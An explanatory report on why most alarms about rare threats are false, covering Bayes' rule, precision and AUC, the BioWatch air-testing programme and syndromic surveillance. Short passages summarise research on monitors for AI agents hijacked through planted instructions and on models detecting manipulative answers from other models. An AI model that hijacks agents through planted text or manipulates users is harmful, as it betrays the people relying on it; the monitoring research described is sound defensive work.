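# False alarms and base rates in AI systems that detect catastrophic threats

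## Why most alarms about rare events are false

Governments and companies run detectors for events that almost never happen, such as a release of anthrax over a city, an intrusion that cripples a network, or a customer using an AI model to prepare an attack of this kind. A detector is any procedure that examines cases one at a time and raises an alarm on some of them, whether it is a laboratory test, a software rule, a trained classifier or a person with a logbook. Almost every case is harmless, but nearly all detectors raise alarms on some harmless cases. When harmless cases outnumber real threats by a million to one, false alarms on even a very small share of them will outnumber all the real threats. Most alarms will then be false, even if the detector performs very well in tests.

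BioWatch, a US Department of Homeland Security programme, tests the air for pathogens. In 2015 it had air collectors in 30 American cities, and staff removed the filters by hand to check them. Congress's auditors counted 149 "false positives" between 2003 and 2014 (WGCU News, 2015). In cybersecurity, teams called security operations centres watch organisations' networks for intruders. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) is a study of the team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose monitoring software raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% of those alerts were related to a successful attack.

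AI companies now run detectors on their customers' requests. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for requests about dangerous biology and diverts them to a less capable model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company at first diverted almost all biology questions, knowing this would hurt many legitimate users. An update in August cut the number of diverted requests by about 85%.

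### The measures and Bayes' rule

The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real threats. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the probability that a detector raises an alarm when a threat is present. The false-positive rate is the probability that it raises an alarm on a harmless case, and specificity is one minus this rate. Most detectors compute a score or a count and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also causes more false alarms, so a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate both depend on the threshold chosen.

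Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real. It matters most to the person who receives an alarm, and it is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which is the share of threats that trigger an alarm. Precision can be a thousand times smaller than sensitivity.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector of AI-written essays with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, used where 1% of essays are AI-written. Out of 10,000 essays, 100 are AI-written and 9,900 are human. The detector flags 95 of the AI essays and 5% of the human ones, which is 495. Of the 590 flags, 95 are right, a precision of 16%. If half of all essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and its precision would be 95%.

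To write this as a formula, let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Threats that set off an alarm make up a share p × s of all cases, and harmless cases that set one off make up a share (1 − p) × f. Therefore:

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule. As p shrinks, so does the numerator, but the denominator's term for harmless cases stays close to f. For any fixed false-positive rate above zero, precision therefore approaches zero as the threat becomes rarer.

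The same rule has a more convenient form in odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives:

odds after the alarm = p / (1 − p) × s / f

The second factor, sensitivity divided by false-positive rate, is called the likelihood ratio, and an alarm multiplies the odds of a real threat by this number. Schnell's essay detector has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, so an alarm turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16%. The first formula mixes the prior odds with the likelihood ratio, but the odds form separates them. This helps when two officials disagree about the prior odds, a fact about the world on which their estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred, because they can still settle the detector's likelihood ratio by testing.

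### One threat in a million

Suppose that one case in a million is a real threat, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 100 million cases, 100 are threats, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,999,900 are harmless, but 0.1% of those, about 100,000, also set off an alarm. So 99 alarms out of roughly 100,100 are real, or about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds of a threat, 1 to 999,999, by the likelihood ratio of 990 gives the same result as odds, about 1 to 1,010. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the same kind of calculation for intrusion detection in 1999.

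The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of a threat by a factor of 990, from one in a million to about one in a thousand. But someone who treats it as a probable attack will be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

For half of the alarms to be real, the odds after an alarm must be even, which requires a likelihood ratio of 999,999. At 99% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because catching every threat with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would only raise the likelihood ratio from 990 to 1,000.

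*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes language models that label posts for breaches of a platform's rules. When one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% means that about half of the posts labelled as breaches break no rule. The paper therefore adjusts its prompts to lower the false-positive rate first, and requires only that recall stay acceptable.

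The base rate of one in a million is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable count of attacks this rare. The odds form shows how much the result depends on it. If real threats were ten times as common, about one alarm in a hundred would be real, and an official would still be right to doubt each one.

### How strong an alarm has to be

Bayes' rule also gives the likelihood ratio a detector needs to reach a target precision. For a target precision a and base rate p, the required ratio is a / (1 − a) × (1 − p) / p. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) tabulates the results. The paper is about the tools American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial, but the bound is arithmetic and holds for any yes-or-no detector, including a human one. The last column below, added here, applies the same formula to the one-in-a-million case.

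| Precision wanted | Ratio needed at a 10% base rate | At 5% | At 3% | At 2% | At 1% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 333,333 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 999,999 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | about 3 million |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | about 9 million |

At a base rate of 1%, a detector must be 99 times as likely to flag a threat as to flag a harmless case for half its alarms to be right. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of the courts' tools at about 2 to 6. Those ratios are far too low for half the tools' alarms to be right, even though violent re-arrest has a base rate of 2% to 5% in most places and is much more common than biological attacks.

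Pollanen proves that recalibrating a detector, meaning rescaling its scores until the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, cannot improve its precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so for every old threshold there is a new one that flags exactly the same cases, with the same likelihood ratio. Recalibration is still useful because it can correct a misleading "98%" to an accurate "1%".

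Raising the threshold, by contrast, changes which cases set off an alarm and usually raises the likelihood ratio, but it also causes the system to miss more threats. For the most widely used of the court tools, Pollanen judges that a cutoff strict enough to reach 50% precision at a 3% base rate would flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to offend.

### How accuracy conceals the problem

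In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day that spring, he had predicted whether conditions favoured a tornado in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
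| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the percentage of forecasts that came true, which was 96.6% for the whole table (2,708 out of 2,803). Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. When an event is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the cases in which it doesn't happen. In the one-in-a-million example, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9999% accurate. The detector with 99% sensitivity is only 99.9% accurate, so anyone judging by accuracy would prefer the one that never raises an alarm.

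Finley's forecasts were much better than this suggests. He caught 55% of the tornadoes with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, a likelihood ratio of 21. The chance of a tornado was 1.8% overall and 28% when he forecast one. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer score the same year, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the sensitivity. Finley scores 0.52 on it, and a forecaster who always writes "no tornado" scores zero. Gilbert's score, which discounts the hits a forecaster would get by chance, is 0.22 for Finley.

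Peirce's score fixes the worst fault of accuracy but does not account for the base rate. The one-in-a-million detector would score 0.989, close to perfect, even though 999 of every 1,000 of its alarms would be false.

Even specialists in forecast verification can mistake one probability for another. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, computes an odds ratio of 45 from Finley's table and interprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. The table has 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so the odds were about 2.6 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a false alarm. The odds ratio means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after a warning as after an all-clear.

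### How the area under the ROC curve conceals it

Machine-learning papers tend instead to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1. The base rate doesn't affect the AUC either. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the classifier has a sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and precision of 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, the first three are still 0.6, but precision drops to 0.33. The paper recommends plotting precision against sensitivity, which makes the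 effect of imbalance visible.

ROC plots are part of the problem because the differences that decide whether a detector is usable are too small to see on them. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, a false-positive rate of 0.1% lies a tenth of a millimetre from the left-hand edge, within the thickness of the axis line. The one-in-a-million rate that would make half the alarms real is a thousand times closer to the edge. Any ROC curve that passes through the one-in-a-million detector's operating point has an area under it of at least 0.989.

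In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how detectors perform when attacks are rare. The detectors monitor AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as mail clients and payment services to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was about 80%. Precision falls to 7.6%, with 12 false alarms for every true one, if 2% of sessions are attacks, and to 0.4% if 0.1% are.

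Abbasi and colleagues also found that the false-positive rate varies with the mix of harmless cases the detector encounters, although the formula treats it as a constant. Their detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that closely resemble an attack. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of harmless cases were used to calculate it.

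Medicine has a larger body of evidence on the same point. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found AUCs between 0.69 and 0.93, specificities above 90% and likelihood ratios of roughly 6.5 to 10. It then applied a ratio of 10 to different populations. Among patients who had left hospital after harming themselves, 16% of whom do so again within a year, 66% of the high-risk flags would be right. For suicide in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01%, the share would be 0.1%.

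Spittal and colleagues attribute some of the high precision reported in the literature to study design, since researchers often assemble samples in which half the people are cases. Samples with many cases also inflate precision when AI systems judge other AI systems. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models could detect hidden manipulation in other models' answers, and found that their precision was high only because manipulative answers were common. It collapsed when only 5% of the answers were manipulative.

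### Three things people call a false alarm

The discussion so far has treated all harmless cases alike, but in practice people use "false alarm" for three situations. The sensor may report something that was never there. It may correctly detect something harmless. Or the alarm may concern a real hostile act that was too weak to matter.

By 2011, BioWatch laboratories had reported a few dozen positive findings, none of which had turned out to come from a deliberate release. There was a long dispute over whether to call them false positives. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the term because the tests had found the DNA they were looking for. Some of the target organisms live naturally in soil and water, and harmless relatives can share the DNA sequence the test detects. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011) took an operational view and counted any detection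 without an attack as a false positive. Both positions are defensible as descriptions of the laboratory work, but a health official deciding whether to hand out antibiotics to a city needs to know whether there was an attack. For that purpose the second usage is right, and a false alarm is any alarm with no attack or misuse behind it, however well the sensor worked.

The distinction is still useful for reducing the number of alarms, because a better assay can prevent alarms caused by a faulty one but not alarms caused by a bacterium that really is in the air.

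Harmless findings account for most of the false-alarm problem in cybersecurity. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts at the Illinois centre as "benign triggers", events that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. A typical example is a warning about an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps to support an old system. AI misuse detection has a similar problem. Anthropic observes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, so a classifier can correctly detect that a question is about growing a pathogen when the person asking is a harmless vaccine developer. Some of Anthropic's false alarms are also deliberate, because it blocks a margin of requests that it considers very likely benign.

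At least another 27% of the Illinois alerts were failed attack attempts, such as password guessing. These are not false alarms in the committee's sense, because somebody was attacking, but they still take up an analyst's time. Whether they count as real depends on what the detector is for. In the same four years of data from the same software, at least 27% of the alerts were real if any hostile act counts as a threat, but 0.01% were real if only a successful compromise counts.

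### What counts as a case

The base rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the rate is seven times as high among users as among messages.

The false-positive rate, like the base rate, changes with the unit, so a detector can't gain a factor of seven just by looking at users instead of messages. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a person who sends 200 harmless messages in a week has an 18% chance of at least one flag. Combining a base rate per user with a false-positive rate per message gives a precision that is far too high.

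The precision of the same detector can depend on whether alarms are counted by filter or by day. Suppose a city tests 30 air filters a day with the detector that flags 99% of contaminated filters and 0.1% of clean ones, and suffers one attack in a hundred years, which contaminates three filters. Over the century, the laboratory tests 1,095,000 filters and gets about three real alarms and 1,095 false ones, so about one positive filter in 370 is real. But officials respond to each day's alarms together, and they see one day with a real alarm and about 1,080 days with only false alarms. Precision is about three times as high by filter as by day, though the officials experience the same alarms either way.

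The Illinois data show the effect on a larger scale. An intruder who broke into one database server in November 2021 set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly all from a single burst of login attempts. Yang and colleagues linked 0.01% of the alerts, more than 11,000, to successful attacks. Only 11 attacks succeeded in the period, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

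## BioWatch: testing the air for known pathogens

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had air collectors running in 20 metropolitan areas. DHS moved that fast by adapting equipment from other air-monitoring programmes. Ten more areas joined in 2005. *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the system had about 600 collectors and a budget of nearly $87 million a year.

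BioWatch can detect an attack only if it comes through the air, in one of the chosen areas, with a pathogen on the programme's list. The list has six pathogens, including anthrax, but officials usually speak of five agents because two are so closely related that DHS treats them as one.

### From air filter to alarm

A collector is about the size of a small refrigerator and stands on a roof, in a transit station or in some other public place. A pump draws air through a filter that traps particles. In most areas a technician removes the filter once a day and takes it to a public health laboratory. Staff there wash the particles into liquid, extract the DNA and run one screening test for each agent.

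If every screening test is negative, the laboratory stops testing that sample. If one is positive, the laboratory verifies it by running several more tests for the same agent, each targeting a different stretch of its DNA. If verification is also positive, even for a sample from just one collector, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR).

Sampling takes up to 24 hours, retrieval and transport up to 4, and laboratory work up to 8. A pathogen that reaches the filter just before the technician arrives can therefore produce a BAR in about 12 hours, while one that arrives at the start of the sampling period can take up to 36. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a funding notice, estimates that it would take up to two days for many victims of an anthrax attack to become critically ill. On that estimate, the slowest BAR would leave officials about 12 hours.

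A BAR is a laboratory finding and does not by itself mean that there has been an attack. A local committee of health officials, emergency responders and others has to decide with DHS whether the public is in danger. They start with little information. DNA outlasts the organism, so a BAR doesn't show that the bacteria on the filter were alive or could have infected anyone.

### The DNA test and its cycle cutoff

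The tests use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. Heat separates the two strands, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each, so one molecule becomes two. The machine repeats this cycle 30 or 40 times. With perfect doubling, one molecule becomes about a billion after 30 cycles and about a trillion after 40. Short pieces of DNA that match the target determine which stretch the enzyme copies.

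Each halving of the target DNA in a sample adds about one cycle to the time it takes for a signal to appear. Laboratories set a cycle cutoff and call the result negative if no signal has appeared by then. If a laboratory lowered its cutoff from 40 cycles to 37, a sample would need about eight times as much target DNA to test positive.

A signal that appears only after many PCR cycles is hard to interpret. It may come from a trace of the real agent, but PCR sometimes copies another organism's DNA, and after enough cycles those copies also reach a measurable amount. A higher cycle cutoff therefore makes the test more sensitive but also produces more false positives. The cutoff is the detector's threshold, with lower numbers being stricter.

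Faint signals may be worth keeping, because a little DNA on one filter could mean that there was much more of the pathogen elsewhere, or that an attack had failed and needed investigating. For this reason, the committee that evaluated BioWatch for the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council in 2011 wanted collectors and tests sensitive enough to detect small quantities.

Even a strict cutoff can't rule out false alarms from near-neighbours, the harmless relatives of a pathogen. If a relative carries the same stretch of DNA and is just as abundant in the air, its signal appears as early as the pathogen's would. To tell the two apart, a laboratory needs to test for a stretch they don't share.

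### The record from 2003 to 2014

Laboratories declared 149 BARs in these 12 years, and officials linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. All 149 came from the tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia. Most came from the tularemia tests, and GAO reports that these tests had detected a harmless relative of *F. tularensis* that lives naturally in the environment.

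Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common close relatives of the target pathogens were. The designers could hardly have used these relatives as hard negatives when checking their tests. BioWatch became the first large survey of them, and it raised alarms when it detected them.

The 2011 committee wrote of "a few dozen" BARs, far fewer than GAO's 149. Each BAR comes from a single collector, so one patch of bacteria drifting over several collectors can produce several BARs. The committee may have counted each such episode once, which could explain part of the gap.

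GAO doesn't state how often a sample led to an alarm, but its figures allow an estimate. About 600 collectors sampled daily produce about 219,000 samples a year. There were 149 alarms in 12 years, or about 12 a year, which is roughly one alarm for every 18,000 samples.

A figure from New York City supports the estimate of the number of samples. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018), Jennifer Rakeman, the director of the city's public health laboratory, said that the laboratory tested more than 27,000 samples a year, over 10% of the national total. That puts the national total below about 270,000. The alarm rate is still only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because BioWatch had fewer collectors in its first two years, some sites changed their filters more than once a day, and the number of alarms varied widely from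 year to year.

A false-positive rate of one in 18,000 is very low, 18 times lower than that of a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases, yet every alarm was false. If one attack per decade had contaminated five filters and the laboratories had detected all five, they would also have declared about 124 false BARs in that decade, so only 4% of the alarms would have been real.

David Brown of Argonne National Laboratory, who models how particles spread through cities, told the same workshop that a BAR from a single collector gives investigators little to work with. Positive results from several collectors at once may help more, but bacteria in the environment can also reach many collectors. On the first day of the United Nations General Assembly in 2010, several New York collectors repeatedly came close to meeting the criteria for one agent, and laboratories up and down the East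 Coast had similar results. Officials eventually decided that the source was probably a naturally occurring organism.

The false-alarm rate also differed greatly between agents. The anthrax test raised no alarms in the whole period, over roughly two million samples or more. When a test gives no false positives in n harmless samples, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is about 1.5 in a million. The tularemia tests produced most of the 149 alarms, so their rate was at least 28 in a million. If the two tests are equally sensitive, an anthrax BAR would be more than ten times as strong evidence of an attack as a tularemia BAR. Officials would therefore be mistaken to discount every BAR because of a decade of tularemia alarms.

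### The dispute over "false positive"

The 2011 committee counted every alarm without an attack as a false positive, but that did not end the disagreement over what to call these alarms. In 2015, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were calling the BARs false positives, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* pointed out that the audit contradicted what DHS officials had been telling the public.

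DHS's argument that the tests had found the DNA they targeted is stronger for some alarms than for others. *F. tularensis* lives naturally in parts of the United States, and when a filter catches it, the test identifies it correctly. The only mistake would be to conclude that somebody released it. But a relative of the bacterium caused most of the alarms. Those filters held the matching stretch of DNA but not the pathogen, so the tests themselves were wrong by GAO's definition of specificity.

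The number of false positives a programme reports also depends on how it defines them. BioWatch had none by DHS's definition and about one in every 18,000 samples by the committee's. Under its own definition alone, DHS would have had nothing to fix, but it started to change the tests in 2011.

### The changes to the tests

GAO describes four changes that reduced, or probably reduced, false alarms. The last column of the table lists a possible drawback of each change, based on how the tests work.

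| Date | Change | Expected effect on false alarms | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Laboratories stop testing for *Brucella* | No more *Brucella* alarms | No warning of a *Brucella* attack |
| August 2011 | Stricter criterion for a positive result (the cycle cutoff) | Fewer alarms from late, weak signals | Laboratories may dismiss faint traces of a real agent |
| November 2011 to December 2012 | New screening tests from a Defense Department programme | Fewer relatives pass screening, because the tests target different stretches of DNA | A dangerous strain without those stretches would pass unnoticed |
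| December 2012 | New verification tests that separate harmful from harmless *Francisella* | Fewer alarms from the relative behind most BARs | An unfamiliar dangerous strain could look harmless |

According to BioWatch officials, DHS dropped *Brucella* because the CDC had moved the bacterium to a lower threat category, not to reduce alarms.

Until 2012, BioWatch used tests developed by the CDC for both screening and verification. It then switched to Defense Department tests for screening, so a sample had to match those first and the verification tests afterwards. A harmless relative of a pathogen is less likely to match both sets of tests, because different people designed them around different stretches of DNA.

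New York had also added its own second verification panel, and DHS later adopted a second panel nationwide for one agent. Rakeman said that fewer samples needed verification after the change in screening, and that the two measures together reduced the laboratory's false positives. Rakeman handled a tenth of the country's samples, so the testimony is useful, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two measures.

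A 2015 National Academies report on the BioWatch tests, cited by GAO, concluded that false positives have no permanent solution because bacteria keep evolving and new relatives of the target pathogens keep appearing. The report recommended that BioWatch keep checking its tests against an updated collection of these near-neighbours.

### Two years without an alarm

There were no BARs from the last change, in December 2012, through the end of 2014. From 2003 to 2012 there had been about 15 a year, a rate that would have produced around 30 in those two years. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although GAO notes that the yearly numbers had varied widely before, for reasons nobody has explained.

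The hoped-for explanation is that the tests had stopped reacting to harmless relatives. But a detector that had become worse at detecting anything would have produced the same two years. If N is the number of samples, p the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the expected number of alarms is:

alarms = N × (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With no attacks, p is zero and the formula reduces to N × f, which does not include sensitivity. A record without attacks can therefore be used to estimate the false-positive rate, but not the share of attacks that the system would catch.

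BioWatch has sometimes produced no alarms for an agent because laboratories were not testing for it. The *Brucella* alarms ended in 2008 because testing for *Brucella* ended. On 4 July 2010, a sample from an outdoor collector on Manhattan's west side met the criteria for one agent even after verification. The city's laboratory had already reported problems with the chemicals used in that step, so officials declared no BAR, and New York, on its own authority, stopped testing for the agent. That may well have been sensible, but while testing was stopped, the city could have had no alarm for that agent, real or false. The episode also shows that the total of 149 depends partly on what officials chose to declare.

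The changes of 2011 and 2012 are harder to judge because they differ in kind. A stricter cutoff lowers the false-positive rate but also reduces sensitivity somewhat, while testing for a better-chosen stretch of DNA can lower the rate with little or no loss of sensitivity. DHS made both kinds of change within 16 months, and the number of alarms can't show how much each contributed.

GAO said the decline was consistent with the tests having become more specific, but that it had not independently analyzed how much of the decline was due to DHS's changes. It also found that DHS had no reliable information on how well the system as a whole could detect an attack.

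Checking whether sensitivity fell requires samples known to contain the target. Since 2011, BioWatch laboratories have run such samples, prepared from old filters with added DNA, alongside the real ones on most days. The results give DHS a rate of missed detections for each test. Molly Isbell, who coordinates this quality programme for the contractor Signature Science, cautioned at the National Academies workshop that these error rates apply to single tests, not to the final decision to declare a BAR.

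### The programme in 2026

DHS spent years trying to replace the manual system. The first candidate, Generation 3, was a "lab-in-a-box" that would collect air, test it every four to six hours and send out the results without human help. DHS cancelled it in April 2014 after difficulties in testing and an analysis that, as the department read it, showed too little benefit for the cost.

Faster testing would have increased the number of false alarms. At a rate of one false alarm per 18,000 tests, 600 machines each running six tests a day would produce about 73 false alarms a year, compared with 12 if each ran one test a day. The real increase might be smaller, since bacteria that linger in the air could set off several tests in a row and officials would treat those as one event. GAO listed false positives among the main challenges for any automatic system.

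BioWatch still works much as it did in 2003, and BD21, a later planned replacement, has not changed that. According to DHS's funding notice of April 2026, collectors in more than 30 metropolitan areas draw air through filters for 24 hours, and operators then carry the filters to a laboratory for PCR testing. The notice offered up to $10 million to agencies in 17 places, including Los Angeles, Houston and Philadelphia, to run the collection. The money covered only the three months to 31 July 2026, and any further funding depended on what was available.

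By then the office in charge of BioWatch, DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, was closing. For years Congress had barred DHS from reorganising itself without permission. According to Painter's (2026) Congressional Research Service report, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, the administration asked for an exception that would let it dismantle the office completely. Congress granted the exception in the 2026 appropriations act and specified where the office's programmes and resources should go.

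Under the act, DHS had the authority to close the office. The source for the closure itself is a post on a specialist blog. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reported in May that the office no longer existed, that DHS had dispersed its staff and functions, and that a coordinator would oversee the work instead of an assistant secretary.

Despite the office's closure, the administration's 2027 budget proposal still includes money for BioWatch, according to *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. The proposal would also bring the office back as a distinct unit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, another part of DHS.

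People still disagree about what the programme needs. In November 2026, 25 years after the anthrax letters, a *New York Times* article argued, broadly, that the government had done too little to modernise and expand BioWatch. The biodefence analyst Al Mauroni objected to the article and said its headline about America remaining vulnerable was click-bait. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) complains that the policy debate neglects prevention and protection, often covering only the response to an attack.

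An expanded BioWatch would still test only for a fixed list of pathogens. The 2011 committee warned that an attacker might use a newly emerging or engineered pathogen, and said that DHS should ideally be able to update the tests quickly. DHS's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, now wants to move away from lists altogether. Wilkinson (2026) reported in September, in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, that the directorate wanted new testing and evaluation sites and partnerships with industry.

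Two months later the directorate chose eight finalists in a competition worth nearly $1 million, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). The finalists are to write algorithms that search the mixed genetic material in environmental samples for known, novel and unknown threats, without relying on a library of reference organisms.

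## Detecting departures from normal in clinic data and air sensors

Since the late 1990s, health departments have looked for outbreaks by counting sick people instead of testing for specific organisms. This is a form of anomaly detection, which means raising an alarm when data depart from a learned or calculated normal pattern. An anomaly detector needs only that normal pattern, so it could in principle catch an attack with a pathogen that nobody had thought to test for. But anything unusual can set it off, and a large city produces unusual data all the time.

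Monitoring clinic data for signs of an outbreak is called syndromic surveillance. Many dangerous infections, including inhaled anthrax, look like flu at first, so a doctor who sees one such patient has no reason to suspect an attack. A health department with figures from every hospital might notice that far more people than usual have come in with a fever. It therefore collects daily counts of emergency visits by symptom, calls to nurse helplines, sales of cold and diarrhoea remedies, or school absences, and software raises an alarm when a count is well above the expected level. American cities and states adopted these systems quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001.

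### A control chart, step by step

Most of the software uses a version of the control chart, which manufacturers developed to detect machines drifting out of adjustment. Suppose a hospital sees an average of 20 patients a day with fever and cough, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the day-to-day variation) of 5. The simplest chart raises an alarm when the daily count is at least three standard deviations above the average, which here means 35 or more patients.

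That rule catches a sudden spike but can miss an outbreak that adds a few patients every day. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for the slower kind. Each day the software works out how many standard deviations the count is above the average, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + standard deviations above average − 0.5)

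It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 4. In this invented example, an outbreak begins on day 4.

| Day | Patients | Standard deviations above average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 17 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 29 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 26 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 30 | 2.0 | 4.4 (alarm) |

The CUSUM raises its alarm on the fourth day of the outbreak. The simple chart never does, because the busiest day has only 30 patients. This outbreak is fairly large, though. If an outbreak added five patients a day, the CUSUM would take about eight days on average to reach its threshold, and by then many victims of an anthrax attack would have been critically ill for days.

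### From one chart to hundreds

A single chart with these settings produces few false alarms, but a health department runs many charts. A city that tracks eight groups of symptoms at 50 hospitals has 400 data streams. The table shows how many false alarms it should expect in a year with no outbreaks, if the counts are independent from day to day and follow a bell curve.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year, one stream | False alarms a year, 400 streams |
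|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above average | 8.3 | about 3,300 |
| Three standard deviations above average | 0.5 | about 200 |
| Three standard deviations, both figures estimated from the past seven days | 5.6 | about 2,300 |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 4 | 1.1 | about 430 |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 5 | 0.4 | about 160 |

The third row matters because the true average is unknown in practice. Visits rise in flu season and differ between Mondays and Sundays, so software often compares each day with the recent past. The Early Aberration Reporting System, which the CDC gave to health departments, used a baseline of seven days. A short baseline follows the seasons well, but seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. When those days are unusually alike, the estimate is too small and an ordinary day can trigger an alarm. This estimation error alone multiplies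 the number of false alarms by about eleven.

To limit false alarms to one a year across all 400 streams, the city would have to set the simple chart's threshold at about 4.35 standard deviations. The example hospital would then need 42 patients in a day, more than twice its average, to trigger an alarm. At three standard deviations, a city that suffered one attack per decade would have about 2,000 false alarms for each real one.

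### What the evaluations found

In 2004 Dena Bravata and colleagues published a systematic review in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Bioterrorism-Related Diseases*. They searched more than 17,000 citations and 8,000 websites and found 115 surveillance systems, nine of them syndromic. Researchers had measured both the sensitivity and specificity of only three. Most health departments therefore had no way to know how well their system detected outbreaks or avoided false alarms.

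In *Syndromic Surveillance: Is It Worth the Effort?* (2004), Michael Stoto, Matthias Schonlau and Louis Mariano used simulation to test how well several algorithms detect outbreaks. They took an urban emergency department's records of patients with flu-like symptoms, about three a day outside winter, and added imaginary outbreaks. They set the algorithms to give a false alarm on 1% of days. In the fast outbreak, 18 extra patients arrived over three days. The chance of an alarm by the end of the second day was only about 50%, even though nine extra patients had arrived by then, three times the usual daily number. When the 18 extra patients arrived over nine days instead, the chance was no better than 50% by the ninth day.

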